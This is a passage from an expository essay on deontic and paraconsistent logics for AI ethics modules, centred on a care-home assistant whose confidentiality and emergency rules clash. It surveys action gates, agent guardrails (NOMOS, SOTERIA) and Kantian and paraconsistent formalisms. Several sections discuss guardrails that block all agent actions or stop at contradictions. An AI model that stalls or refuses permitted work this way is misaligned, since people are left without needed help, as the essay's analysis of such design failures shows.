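| INVALID | No | Yes |
| SATISFIABLE | Yes | Yes |
| IMPOSSIBLE | No | No |

A bare classical reasoner would treat the last case as proof of both the answer and its opposite. The guardrail labels that case separately, so it acts as a kind of consistency gate.

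In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave, and another makes anybody with six months' service or less ineligible. A full-time employee with three months' service is therefore both eligible and ineligible, so the result is IMPOSSIBLE. The finding can also list the conflicting rules. Each time the service builds a policy, it produces a quality report that flags such conflicts in advance so that people can rewrite the rules.

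According to AWS, conflicting rules produce this result only for requests that involve them. Each request comes with its own facts, so a request about somebody with three years' service triggers only the rule that grants leave, and the solver finds no contradiction. The care-home module keeps its facts from one question to the next, so once e is among them, every question involves the clash.

Even so, the conflict can affect an answer that looks sound. Together, the two leave rules imply that every full-time employee has more than six months' service, just as the care-home rules implied that no resident was in danger. If a chatbot told a new full-time employee that they had more than six months' service, and the employee had not mentioned a start date, the solver would probably rate the statement VALID.

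AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the guardrail returns findings without blocking anything, and the application decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. The developer therefore has to build the action gate. A gate that withholds only INVALID answers would let an IMPOSSIBLE one through, while one that shows only VALID answers would hold it back.

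### When doing nothing breaks a rule

Several of the gates respond to a clash by stopping the machine. In the care home, stopping breaks the emergency rule, because the record stays confidential if the assistant does nothing. A prohibition gate that treated withholding the record as an act would have to block it, since Od is the same as F¬d. It would also have to block disclosure, but the assistant must do one or the other.

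Programs usually avoid this puzzle because they don't submit inaction to the gate. They do nothing when the gate blocks every action. The confidentiality rule therefore overrides the emergency rule whenever the two conflict, although nobody decided that it should.

The intensive care example has the same problem. The life-support robot can harmlessly suspend its behaviour while humans deliberate, because the equipment keeps running, but if the pain-medication robot does so, it delays the medication, which the benevolent code forbids. Bringsjord and colleagues mention a code that classifies withholding pain medication as impermissible, and they quote the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids harm through inaction. Suspension is therefore safe only for some duties, and the designers have to work out which ones.

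Recent guardrails for language-model agents face a milder form of the difficulty, where the rules do not conflict but still leave the agent unable to proceed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules that block or allow an agent's use of tools. The instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past this step. Simple automatic checks caught this and related faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

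Many such policies restrict how an agent acts but don't require it to act. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's rule that an agent must check whether a passenger has already flown before it cancels a booking. An agent that never cancels anything obeys the rule but is useless, so the paper measures completed tasks as well as violations. Its system drafts a plan before the agent uses any tool and checks that no step leads to a dead end. If a monitor later blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find another route. On 207 tasks, the system committed no violations, and its average task completion rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives.

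This works when the rules leave some acceptable route open. In the care home emergency there is none, because the assistant must either disclose the record or withhold it. Pausing to call staff helps only if someone answers before the ambulance crew needs the record.

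## The argument for demanding consistent rules

The care home would have had no trouble if somebody had noticed earlier that its two rules could clash and had rewritten one. People who defend classical logic for an ethics module usually see a contradiction as a fault that people should repair. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Ava Thomas Wright goes further, arguing that when the rules are laws, leaving a clash unsettled is unjust, and that a machine's logic should expose the clash so that someone with the proper authority can settle it.

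### Written laws and enforced duties

Wright starts from Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law. Kant held that people are equals, so when two of them disagree about their rights, neither may force a private opinion on the other, however sincere. They need a public authority, with legislators and judges, to decide for everyone. Kant also separated duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. Honouring a contract is a duty of right, while helping others is usually a duty of virtue, partly because threats can change what people do but not why they do it.

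Kant also claimed that a collision of duties is "not even conceivable". Wright thinks this is false as a description of real legal systems. Suppose one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. If a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base, drivers there have two incompatible duties, although nobody was irrational. She therefore reads Kant's claim as a standard that law ought to meet. On this reading, laws as written may conflict, but the duties the state enforces must be consistent.

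In her master's thesis *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues that rules must be consistent because a state that could punish drivers both for stopping and for not stopping would be using force arbitrarily, and nobody could consent to that.

On this view, SDL is inadequate because principle D makes the stop-sign case impossible to describe. Paraconsistent logics can describe it, but Wright objects that they admit contradictory duties as "first-class citizens", letting reasoning about other matters continue without requiring anyone to withdraw or qualify either duty. She makes the same objection to logics that restrict inheritance or aggregation, such as Goble's. She also mentions that paraconsistent logics lose some useful inferences, but does not treat that as decisive.

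### The minor who kills

Wright takes her main example from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, and another forbids them to punish minors. The defendant is a minor who has intentionally killed someone. With k for the intentional killing, m for the defendant's being a minor and p for punishment, the statutes are k → Op and m → O¬p. Together with the facts, they yield both Op and O¬p.

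Suppose punishment always means prison. With full inheritance, the duty to punish implies a duty to imprison. With Goble's restricted inheritance, that step fails because the court also has a duty not to punish. The court would conclude that it must punish the defendant and that it must not, but it could conclude nothing about prison. Wright thinks this misses the point of admitting conflicts, which should "stimulate rational inference rather than shut it down". The court needs to compare its options. It could limit the homicide statute to adults, limit the protection of minors to those who have not killed, or declare that one statute takes priority.

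She generates the options with answer set programming. In its notation, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign is ordinary negation. The word `not` is weaker, since `not m` holds whenever the program cannot derive m. The obvious encoding gives each statute an exception for the cases that the other one covers:

```
k. m.             % a minor who has killed
p :- k, not m.    % homicide law, with minors excepted
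-p :- m, not k.   % protection of minors, with killers excepted
```

This program has a single answer set, {k, m}. Both exceptions apply, so neither statute applies, and the only conclusions are the facts. If the statutes had no exceptions, the program would derive both p and -p and would have no answer set.

Wright's own encoding gives each statute a named qualification, q1 or q2. The extra fact `a` records that there is an action to judge.

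```
k. m. a.
p :- k, not q1.    % rule 1: punish killers
q1 :- a, not p.    % qualification of rule 1
-p :- m, not q2.   % rule 2: do not punish minors
q2 :- a, not -p.   % qualification of rule 2
```

A rule now counts as qualified whenever the program does not derive its conclusion. There are three answer sets:

- {k, m, a, q2, p}: the court punishes the minor, and the law protecting minors has an exception.
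- {k, m, a, q1, -p}: the court does not punish the minor, and the homicide law has an exception.
- {k, m, a, q1, q2}: both laws have exceptions, and the court decides nothing.

The set that decides nothing is consistent, but it leaves the dispute open, and on Kant's account the purpose of public law is to close it. Wright removes it by requiring a ruling:

```
:- not ruling.
ruling :- p.
ruling :- -p.
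```

The top line rejects every answer set without a ruling, and the other two lines make either verdict count as a ruling. Two answer sets remain, and somebody must select exactly one of them, which logicians call credulous reasoning. A sceptical reasoner would accept only what the two sets share, namely that a minor has killed someone. Wright rejects scepticism here because the court will either punish the minor or not, and both would be wrongful without a ruling. If the chosen answer set requires punishing the minor, she must go to prison, and otherwise no such duty arises.

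### How the system avoids explosion

Wright's system combines a classical base with non-monotonic rules. Each answer set is classically consistent, so it contains no contradiction from which explosion could follow. The conflict between the statutes appears as a choice between answer sets, never as p and -p in the same set. In the encoding by Gupta and colleagues, obligations were constraints that could not be overridden, so a conflict left no answer set. Wright's rules can be overridden, and each answer set lists the ones that were.

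The method also works in the care home. If each rule has a qualification and a ruling on disclosure is required, there is one answer set on an ordinary day, in which the assistant keeps the record confidential. In an emergency there are two, one for disclosing the record and one for withholding it. Neither contains u, so the conflict leads to no conclusion about the medicine cabinet.

The program cannot set aside contradictory facts, because only its rules have qualifications. If one sensor reported an emergency and another reported none, it would have to accept both reports. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a conference paper with the same Kantian argument, notes that contradictions between facts still lead to explosion in such systems.

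Wright also considers a killing in self-defence, where one rule forbids murder and another permits force against an attacker. The program returns one answer set that forbids the shooting and one that permits it. Criminal law settled this question long ago, so she writes self-defence into the murder rule as an explicit exception, and only the answer set that permits the shooting remains. She keeps the general qualification in the rule so that later cases, such as insanity, can limit the rule further.

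A designer would have to refine these small demonstrations. Wright writes the law on minors sometimes as O¬p and sometimes as ¬Op, but these differ, because a court with no duty to punish might still be free to do so. Her self-defence program avoids this problem by using separate terms for what is forbidden and what is merely not required. The ruling constraint is also too crude. If the defendant is neither a killer nor a minor, no statute applies, so no ruling is possible and the program has no answer set. In a module that governs many acts, the self-defence version of the constraint would accept a ruling on any one of them and could leave the others undecided, so each act that some rule covers would need its own constraint.

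### Does the demand extend to ethics?

In her thesis, Wright exempts conflicts between purely ethical duties from the demand for consistency, because nobody may rightfully enforce those duties, and she allows that some ethical conflicts may have no solution. Her argument therefore covers only part of a typical rule book. For example, a care home's rules might combine privacy law, house policy and a manufacturer's manual, and her argument clearly applies only to the privacy law.

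For clashes between law and ethics, Wright (2022) argues separately, in *Rightful Machines*, a book chapter with the same title as the thesis, that duties of right take priority. On this view, you may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, because public law has already settled his right to life, while your duty to save the five is only ethical.

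This has an uncomfortable result in the care home. If the ban on disclosure is law and the duty to help is only ethical, the assistant must withhold the record while the resident dies. If a statute also requires help, as one in Minnesota does at the scene of a car accident, both duties are legal and a public authority must decide between them.

Part of the argument seems to apply to machines. A machine that takes sides when people disagree about their rights imposes its designers' opinion on somebody, which is what Kant objected to. Designers therefore have good reason not to settle such disputes silently. But this does not show that a sound set of ethical rules must be free of conflict, since people can make one another promises that cannot all be kept.

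### Who gives the ruling in an emergency?

Wright argues that courts and legislatures, not programmers or logicians, should set the priorities between laws. In the thesis she warns against building in even the familiar principle that a more specific rule overrides a more general one. If the law punishes killers but exempts soldiers, and all soldiers are killers, the exemption is more specific and would override the punishment, even though a particular soldier's killings may be war crimes.

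An ambulance crew cannot wait for a court to resolve a conflict between obligations. Wright's program lists the two remaining answer sets but has no rule for choosing between them at run time. If an action gate acts on a single answer set from the solver, the solver's search order determines which one it uses.

Wright's texts differ on what someone may do before any authority has ruled. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* says that a person may in practice resolve the conflict as they wish. In the thesis, Wright says such a decision would be lawless unless an explicit rule grants some discretion. In the 2022 chapter, she suggests that people reasonably fall back on violating as few rights as possible, but then doubts that justice would allow this. She also says in the thesis that a machine's behaviour should "degrade gracefully" when the law is unsettled, and that a separate ethical system might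 help then. A machine built on her principles would therefore still need some way to rank the alternatives.

An authority can also act in advance, for example by passing a rule that grants discretion in emergencies. Existing law sometimes settles a machine's behaviour without addressing the case directly. Wright imagines five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. The car can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for deaths regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs them less than five. If the victims' negligence rules out compensation, manufacturers will program it to continue. Wright regards both regimes as legitimate.

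The example does show that law can determine a machine's choice before the accident. However, it does so through the cost of damages. No legislature in the story has explicitly ruled on whom the car should hit, as she argues one should.

### Looking for clashes before deployment

If rulings take time, designers should look for clashes early. One method is VEPA's check on pairs of rules. Another, suggested by Wright's encoding, is to run the program on every combination of facts and seek a ruling on any that leaves more than one answer set. In the care home, the only such combination would be the emergency, and staff or lawyers could then decide whether to add the missing exception to the ban.

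The work of checking rules for consistency grows quickly with the number of rules. Wright notes that the possible answer sets correspond to combinations of qualifications, so two rules give four combinations and ten rules give 1,024, although the solver discards most of them. The check will also raise false alarms about combinations of facts that can never occur, unless somebody writes down the background knowledge that excludes them. A check can also fail because of the encoding, as happened when Nitpick found no model of the data-protection rules.

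A more basic limit is that a program can only examine circumstances that its designers have represented with symbols. Lawmakers could have found the stop-sign clash between the two traffic laws only if they had thought to represent the locations of signs and military bases. Checking beforehand should therefore reduce the number of clashes a machine meets, but it cannot guarantee that none will occur.

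### Kantian ethics in formal logic

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalizes Kant's ethics using the same tools as the data-protection experiment, Isabelle/HOL and Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic. It adds an axiom for Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which says roughly that people may act only on principles that everyone could follow. In the interpretation that Singh adopts, a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone followed it. Falsely promising to repay a loan fails, for example, because lenders would stop believing such promises.

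Singh then tested whether her system had the properties she expected of Kantian ethics. One test, "Obligations Never Contradict", is principle D under another name. Her system passed, but Carmo and Jones's logic without her axiom failed, as did an older formalization by Moshe Kroy. She also tested whether separate duties to do A and B amount to a single duty to do both. She proved that this property rules out conflicts, since the base logic does not allow a duty to do the impossible.

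She also checked her axioms for consistency, and Nitpick found a model. Along the way she discovered that the universal-law axiom is inconsistent if it covers principles whose circumstances already contain the act, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so she excluded them. This is a small example of the practice Wright recommends, in which a contradiction leads to a better rule.

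The model shows only that the axioms are consistent. If a designer added the care-home rules and an emergency, the system would contain Od, O¬d and a theorem that two such duties never both hold. Isabelle's logic is classical, so every statement would then follow.

Singh deals with apparent conflicts by describing the act more carefully. In one puzzle for Kantians, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home, so honesty seems to conflict with protecting her. Singh follows Christine Korsgaard, who argues that the murderer is concealing his purpose, so you would be lying to a liar. Isabelle proved that this lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions about belief were too weak to produce a prohibition and went unused. The proof therefore shows that no ban on the lie followed from what Singh had written down, but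 it does not derive an exception to a general duty of honesty.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, built a new logic for the same formula. It evaluates an act together with its purpose. The combination is impermissible if a contradiction follows when the agent wills it and also wills that everyone act in the same way. The method needs a consistent starting point, so Olson assumes that the description of the world is consistent and that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. If the description were inconsistent, every act would lead to a contradiction and so be impermissible. Every act would also be obligatory, because Olson defines an act as obligatory if omitting it is impermissible.

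Olson does not discuss conflicts between duties, and the definitions do not seem to rule them out. Under Olson's rules, acting for a purpose commits the agent to the claim that the act achieves that purpose. Neither disclosing a medical record nor withholding it can make it rain, so doing either for that purpose is impermissible. It follows that disclosing the record to make it rain is both impermissible and obligatory.

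Because the logic accounts for purposes, it can permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient without a special exception to a rule against harm. But people still have to supply the description of the act. Olson points out that the logic might permit a murder described as destroying a collection of cells. Singh likewise leaves open how a machine should decide which circumstances belong in the description. In both systems, then, describing the act requires some of the judgement that Wright gives to courts.

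### The paraconsistent reply

A defender of paraconsistent logic can agree that people should settle conflicts between laws and still reject Wright's objection. A logic determines what follows from premises, but it cannot oblige anyone to change them. Her system cannot do so either, since without the extra ruling constraint, the answer set that leaves the conflict undecided would remain, and even with the constraint somebody has to choose between the other two. A designer could add a similar requirement to a paraconsistent module. Whenever the module derived both Od and O¬d, it could record the rules involved, alert the staff and request a ruling, while the assistant continued to reason about the medicine cabinet.

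Whether such a module accepts contradictory duties depends on what O means. If O only reports what the rule book says, Wright does not object to deriving both Od and O¬d, since she agrees that rule books contain such conflicts. She objects if the module treats both duties as final verdicts. A designer could use a paraconsistent logic for the rules as written and still require consistency in what the action gate enforces.

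Wright has doubts about her own choice too. In the thesis and the 2022 chapter, she reports Alchourrón's complaint that non-monotonic logics blur the difference between describing the law and changing it. Clashing rules can stay in such a system indefinitely if a priority recorded elsewhere prevents a contradiction. She suggests that belief revision may suit Kant's demand better, because it would make every refinement of a law explicit. Belief revision is a family of formal methods for adding, removing and revising statements while keeping the set consistent. The best-known version, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

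Her system does have a practical advantage that does not depend on Kant. It works out the consequences of each option separately, so a judge can see that prison follows from only one of them. A paraconsistent logic would normally put both duties into a single set of conclusions, and somebody would have to separate them before comparing the results.

A machine that stops at every contradiction also gives its owners a strong reason to repair the rules, a repair they could more easily put off if the machine kept working. Wright offers no evidence about how often people delay such repairs, and in the care home the harm from stopping would fall on the resident.

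## How paraconsistent logic contains a clash

To keep working during an emergency, the care-home assistant needs a logic in which Od and O¬d do not yield Ou. Logicians have extended two families of paraconsistent logic to cover duties. One starts from Graham Priest's "logic of paradox" (LP), published in 1979, which adds a third truth value. The other goes back to the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa, and it loosens the meaning of "not" and adds a way to mark statements that must still obey the classical rules.

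### Three truth values

In classical logic every statement is either true or false. LP adds the value *both*, for a statement that is true and false at once. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves the value *both* unchanged.

| p | ¬p |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| false | true |

"And" and "or" depend on a ranking of the values, with true at the top and false at the bottom. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. The order of p and q makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

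| p | q | p∧q | p∨q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | both | both | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| both | both | both | both |
| both | false | false | both |
| false | false | false | false |

A statement *holds* if its value is true or both, which logicians call the designated values. An inference is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises hold. In classical logic no assignment makes d and ¬d true together, so the step from d and ¬d to u has no counterexample. In LP there is a counterexample in which d has the value both and u is false. Then ¬d also has the value both, so the two premises hold and the conclusion does not. The same assignment refutes disjunctive syllogism, which the classical proof of explosion relies on.

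LP keeps the law of non-contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ¬(d∧¬d) holds under every assignment, but when d is both true and false, so is the law.

Classical logic treats the emergency rule, e → Od, as another way of writing ¬e∨Od. In LP, that formula holds whenever e is both true and false, even if Od is false. Because LP always leaves open that e is both, the assistant could never infer its duty from the rule and a report of an emergency, however reliable the report. *Tolerating Inconsistencies* (Mishra and Sarma, 2022) uses a version of LP with a separate conditional, where p → q is true if p is only false and otherwise has the same value as q. This restores detachment, so q must hold whenever p and p → q both hold.

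### Duties in LP

Mishra and Sarma keep SDL's idea of duty as truth in every acceptable situation in a logic called DLP, which they take from a survey by C. A. Middelburg. They call the acceptable situations ideal worlds and, like SDL, assume that there is at least one. The value of Op depends on the value of p in those worlds:

- Op is true if p is true in every ideal world.
- Op is false if p is false in at least one ideal world.
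- Otherwise, Op is both.

For the care home, suppose there is one ideal world, in which d is both and u is false. In the actual world a resident's life is in danger, so e is true. The formulas then have these values in the actual world:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| e | true |
| e → Od | both |
| Od | both |
| O¬d | both |
| O(d∧¬d) | both |
| Ou | false |

The two rules, the fact and both duties about the record hold, but the duty to unlock the medicine cabinet does not. The actual world need not contain any contradiction about the record. If the assistant has not yet sent anything, d is false there and not also true.

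Both explosion proofs now fail. The proof without principle D reaches O(d∧¬d), because aggregation still works in DLP, but it then needs (d∧¬d) → u, which is false in the ideal world. The proof with D fails at disjunctive syllogism.

D remains valid. If p holds in every ideal world, then ¬p is not simply true in any of them, so O¬p is either false or both true and false, and ¬O¬p holds. The clash therefore still produces a contradiction, because the module derives both that the assistant must disclose the record and that it has no duty to disclose it. The contradiction does not spread to conclusions about the cabinet.

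With DLP, most of the action gates give the same result for the cabinet as they did before the emergency. The module can prove neither Pu nor Fu, so the permission gate keeps the cabinet locked and the prohibition gate lets the assistant unlock it. The consistency gate would still stop the assistant, so the designers would have to remove it or narrow what it checks. The record remains a problem because the permission gate would allow the assistant to disclose it and the prohibition gate would not.

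### A record both disclosed and not disclosed

Whenever Od and O¬d hold in DLP, both d and ¬d hold in every ideal world, so d is both true and false in all of them. In this example, the record is therefore both disclosed and not disclosed in every ideal world.

Mishra and Sarma say agents should strive for the ideal, but it is hard to see how the assistant could strive to both send the file and not send it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a contract to break that same contract, which a person breaks if and only if they keep it. It adds that how anyone could, in general, both do and not do something is beyond the scope of logic. Sending a file is different, because the data either leave the care home's system or stay in it.

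The assistant could send the ambulance crew only the resident's allergies and current medication, which may be a sensible compromise. If this seems to count as both disclosing and not disclosing the record, d is too vague, and the designers should replace it with separate statements for each part of the record.

A search gate would gain nothing from DLP, since no course of action fulfils both duties. A planner that treated ideal worlds as goals would look for a way to both send the file and not send it. It makes more sense for a machine to treat an ideal world as a list of what the rules demand. If d is both true and false in that world, then one rule demands disclosure and another demands the opposite, and we need not suppose that any situation could satisfy both.

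### Marking statements as consistent

Da Costa and Walter Carnielli published the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. Mishra and Sarma quote them as expecting real moral codes to contain contradictions as well as conflicting duties, because the codes' concepts are subtle and imprecise.

Their system extends da Costa's logic C1, which has two truth values but a looser "not". If p is false, ¬p must be true, but if p is true, ¬p may be true or false. A contradiction by itself therefore doesn't imply every statement, but p, ¬p and ¬(p∧¬p) together do. Da Costa used ¬(p∧¬p) to express that p is well behaved.

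Later logicians, starting with Carnielli and João Marcos, separated these ideas. In their *logics of formal inconsistency*, a new symbol ∘p means that p is consistent, and it need not be equivalent to ¬(p∧¬p). The simplest of these logics, mbC, has one axiom for the new symbol:

∘p → (p → (¬p → q))

Explosion applies only to statements marked as consistent (∘p). *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox* (Coniglio and Peron, 2009) studies several ways of adding duties to such a logic. One of its systems, DmbC, keeps the axiom K and the rule of necessitation from SDL. In DmbC there is always at least one ideal world, and no ideal world contains p, ¬p and ∘p together.

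Suppose d and ¬d are both true in the assistant's only ideal world and u is false. Then Od and O¬d hold and Ou does not, as in DLP. Unlike in DLP, the module does not have to conclude that the assistant has no duty to disclose, because Od does not imply ¬O¬d with a negation this weak. The designers would therefore have to give a permission gate explicit permissions, even for obligatory acts.

Designers can use the mark to restore explosion for the obligations they choose. If they add O∘d, which means that disclosure behaves consistently in every ideal world, then Od and O¬d imply everything, including Ou and the claim that the resident is in perfect health. If they add O∘u instead, there is no explosion as long as the rules do not clash over the cabinet.

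Designers could easily mark the wrong statement. The assistant either discloses the record or does not, so ∘d looks obviously true, and it does no harm as a fact about the actual world. But if the designers add ∘d as a law of the logic, necessitation turns it into O∘d, and the next emergency causes an explosion. Coniglio and Peron note that adding ∘p for every statement turns DmbC back into SDL.

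Whether the logic contains a clash also depends on which negation the ban uses. DmbC can define a second, classical negation, ∼p, which means that p implies every statement. A ban on disclosure can therefore be O¬d, which Coniglio and Peron call a prima facie prohibition, or O∼d, which they call a strong prohibition. The logic tolerates a clash between Od and O¬d, but a clash between Od and O∼d implies every statement.

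Reordering the parts of a rule, even just to tidy it, could change what the module derives. In mbC, p∧q and q∧p imply each other, but ¬(p∧q) and ¬(q∧p) do not. A ban on "copying and emailing the record" would therefore not yield a ban on "emailing and copying the record" unless the designers marked the combination as consistent.

A logic can be paraconsistent without tolerating conflicting duties. Coniglio and Peron also describe SDmbC, which tolerates contradictions between ordinary statements but in which a conflict of obligations implies everything. An assistant using SDmbC could cope with one sensor reporting an emergency and another reporting none, but it would still derive Ou from the clash between the confidentiality and emergency rules. Designers choosing a reasoner should therefore test it on Od and O¬d as well as on d and ¬d.

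### Chisholm's paradox

Coniglio and Peron tried out their logics on a puzzle published by Roderick Chisholm in 1963:

1. A man has a duty to visit his neighbours and help them.
2. He has a duty to see to it that, if he visits, he lets them know in advance.
3. If he stays at home, he has a duty not to announce a visit.
4. He stays at home.

The sentences are compatible, and none follows from the others. The data-protection rules have the same form, with lawful processing in place of going to help. If a designer writes them in SDL in the same way, the man has both a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, and any statement can be derived. Other ways of writing them in SDL make one sentence a consequence of another.

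Coniglio and Peron considered twelve ways of writing the four sentences in DmbC, using a variant about a man who gets a woman pregnant and may have to marry her. Nine of the twelve kept the sentences independent, and none of those nine led to explosion. Four of the nine implied only that the man must marry her, which is the answer most people expect. One implied only that he must not, two implied both duties, and two implied neither.

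Coniglio and Peron conclude that principle D is only part of the problem, because classical logic also creates unwanted connections between sentences. For example, whenever nobody is in danger (¬e), the stray duty e → Ou follows in classical logic. It does not follow in these paraconsistent logics, because e may also be true when ¬e is. The assistant therefore no longer acquires such duties automatically, unless the designers mark e as consistent.

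Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, accept that these results are formally correct but think the logics address the wrong puzzle. They argue that a good solution should explain what people had misunderstood about the case. Chisholm's paradox is a puzzle about how duties relate to conditions, and a logic that merely tolerates clashes does not explain that relation.

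Vaz and Maruchi also criticize the appeal to prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. With the murderer at the door, for example, you have prima facie duties to be honest and to protect the victim. Once you have weighed them, your duty all things considered is to lie. They object that every duty in Chisholm's story is already a duty all things considered, so the distinction does not help.

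If a designer moved the original SDL formulas for the data-protection rules into DmbC, the module would no longer derive a duty to kill the boss. It would still derive both a duty to erase the data and a duty not to, because changing the logic would not correct the badly written rule that produces the mistaken duty.

### Logics for moral dilemmas

Vaz and Maruchi suggest using these logics for moral dilemmas instead, since there the duties themselves conflict. They define a dilemma as a situation in which p and q are both obligatory but cannot both be done. Their example is Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, who can save either her son or her daughter. If she refuses to choose, the guards will kill both.

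Philosophers who deny that there are real dilemmas can derive a contradiction from this description in two ways:

- Saving the son makes it impossible to save the daughter. If duties extend to whatever they make necessary, Sophie must not save her daughter. But she must save her, and by principle D the two duties cannot both exist.
- By aggregation, Sophie must save both children. If "ought" implies "can", it is possible to save both, but it is not.

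Anyone who believes in dilemmas usually has to reject at least one principle used in each argument. A paraconsistent logic lets them accept the contradiction instead, because it doesn't allow every statement to be derived from a contradiction.

Of Coniglio and Peron's systems, Vaz and Maruchi prefer DPI, in which the consistency mark applies directly to duties. The symbol is ⊟, and its axiom is

⊟p → (Op → (O¬p → Oq))

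The formula ⊟p can be read to mean that p describes an act in a situation that is not a dilemma. Sophie's situation is a dilemma, so ⊟p does not hold for saving her daughter, and her conflicting duties do not make everything obligatory. Someone who denies that dilemmas exist can use the same logic and assert ⊟p for every act.

Vaz and Maruchi reject the alternative system DmbC because it marks a duty with O∘p. On a common reading of ∘, this would mean that p morally ought to be conclusively established as true or false, which is an odd thing for morality to require. They also reject another of Coniglio and Peron's systems, which has weak and strict obligations and in which only conflicts between strict obligations cause explosion. They reply that both duties in a dilemma are duties in the strongest sense.

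They also like that DPI confines the damage to duties if someone wrongly asserts ⊟p. The agent's "moral standards are blown out of the window", but the error doesn't spread to ordinary facts. This is less useful for a machine, because the action gate depends on the duties. If the designers asserted ⊟d, an emergency would still make it obligatory to unlock the cabinet, just as it does when they delete D from SDL. The assistant would only avoid concluding that the resident was in perfect health.

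It is also unclear who should decide whether to assert ⊟d. On Vaz and Maruchi's account, people learn that they face a dilemma by experiencing their situation as one in which they cannot avoid doing wrong. Designers can't rely on the assistant having such an experience. They could instead program it to assume ⊟p for every act and withdraw the assumption when a clash appears, which is roughly how adaptive logics work.

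### True contradictions

Some philosophers think that a paraconsistent logic describes morality correctly because some moral contradictions are true. In the best-known example, from Helen Bohse, conjoined twins will both die unless surgeons separate them, and only one can survive the operation. The twins are alike in every relevant way, so it seems that the surgeons ought to save the baby on the left and, since the same reasoning applies to the other baby, that they ought not to.

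Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, argues that dilemmas are logically inconsistent. She thinks people cannot give up either the belief that dilemmas exist or the principles that lead to the contradiction, because both rest on intuitions at the basis of morality. She therefore regards the contradiction as both true and false. Weber (2007), in *On Paraconsistent Ethics*, takes a similar view and calls acts that are both necessary and impossible "hypererogatory".

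In *Moral Dilemmas Reconsidered*, Vacek (2024) discusses a case from Weber in which a government executive cheats in elections and the opposition can remove him only by cheating too. The opposition ought to remove him, so it must cheat, but cheating is wrong. Vacek concludes that the opposition is obliged both to cheat and not to cheat, which is impossible.

This conclusion depends on the principle of aggregation. Somebody who rejects it can say that the opposition has two duties and will break one of them, without accepting any true contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rejecting aggregation among several ways to avoid the contradiction, along with denying that "ought" implies "can". Vaz and Maruchi say that believing in dilemmas leads to true contradictions if one also accepts a principle such as "ought implies can". The case for true contradictions therefore depends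 on keeping all the principles, as Bohse does deliberately.

Mishra and Sarma's main example is from the *Mahabharata*, the Indian epic. The warrior Arjuna has a duty to fight the enemies who unjustly took his family's kingdom and a duty not to kill them, because they include his teachers, elders and friends. In DLP both duties hold and no unrelated duty follows, as in the care home example.

In the epic, however, Arjuna's adviser Krishna resolves the contradiction by distinguishing duties in ordinary situations from duties in extraordinary ones, and he says that in war Arjuna must fight. This makes an exception to a rule, as changing the confidentiality rule to ¬e → O¬d does. Mishra and Sarma acknowledge that DLP cannot express this answer. They propose adding ideal worlds that match the actual context but leave the details to future work.

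### Inconsistent records

A machine can also store a contradiction without anyone claiming that the contradiction is true. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. Each statement has one of four values, depending on whether the computer has received reports that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. Suppose that a fall sensor reports an emergency and a nurse reports that the resident is fine. Then e has the value "both". This value describes only the reports, since the resident is either in danger or not.

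LP has no value for missing information. Adding one as a fourth value gives first-degree entailment, a weaker logic in which not even e∨¬e is guaranteed to hold. The fourth value suits rule books because they have gaps as well as conflicts. Grana describes a deontic logic meant to handle both gaps and conflicts in ethical and legal systems.

An engineer needs to read the contradiction as an inconsistent record rather than as true. The care-home rules clash because the designers overlooked an exception, and nothing about the clash suggests a deep truth about morality. If the module treated the contradiction as true, nobody would have a reason to repair it. On the record reading, staff can ask where each duty came from and correct the rules. The truth tables are the same on either reading, so the assistant can still draw the same conclusions. The record reading also meets part of Wright's objection,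 because the module stores the duties without endorsing them.

The record reading does not assume that every conflict is a mistake. Puga and da Costa, in *Sobre una lógica deóntica no clásica*, say that their paraconsistent system can handle both real and merely prima facie dilemmas. An engineer can likewise leave open whether a conflict is real. Even if the twins' case is a true contradiction, a hospital's computer only has to record both duties and alert the doctors.

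But a list of demands doesn't settle what to do, so a gate that discloses the record whenever Od holds would treat one demand as the final decision.

Inconsistent facts cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the designers have repaired the confidentiality rule, so that the two rules are e → Od and ¬e → O¬d, but the fall sensor and the nurse disagree about whether e holds. In DLP a statement with the value *both* still triggers any rule that depends on it, so e yields Od, ¬e yields O¬d, and the assistant again has conflicting duties about the record. As before, the clash does not affect whether the medicine cabinet is locked. But the rules are now correct, so rewriting them would not help, and somebody has to check on the resident.

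## What paraconsistent logic stops a machine from deriving

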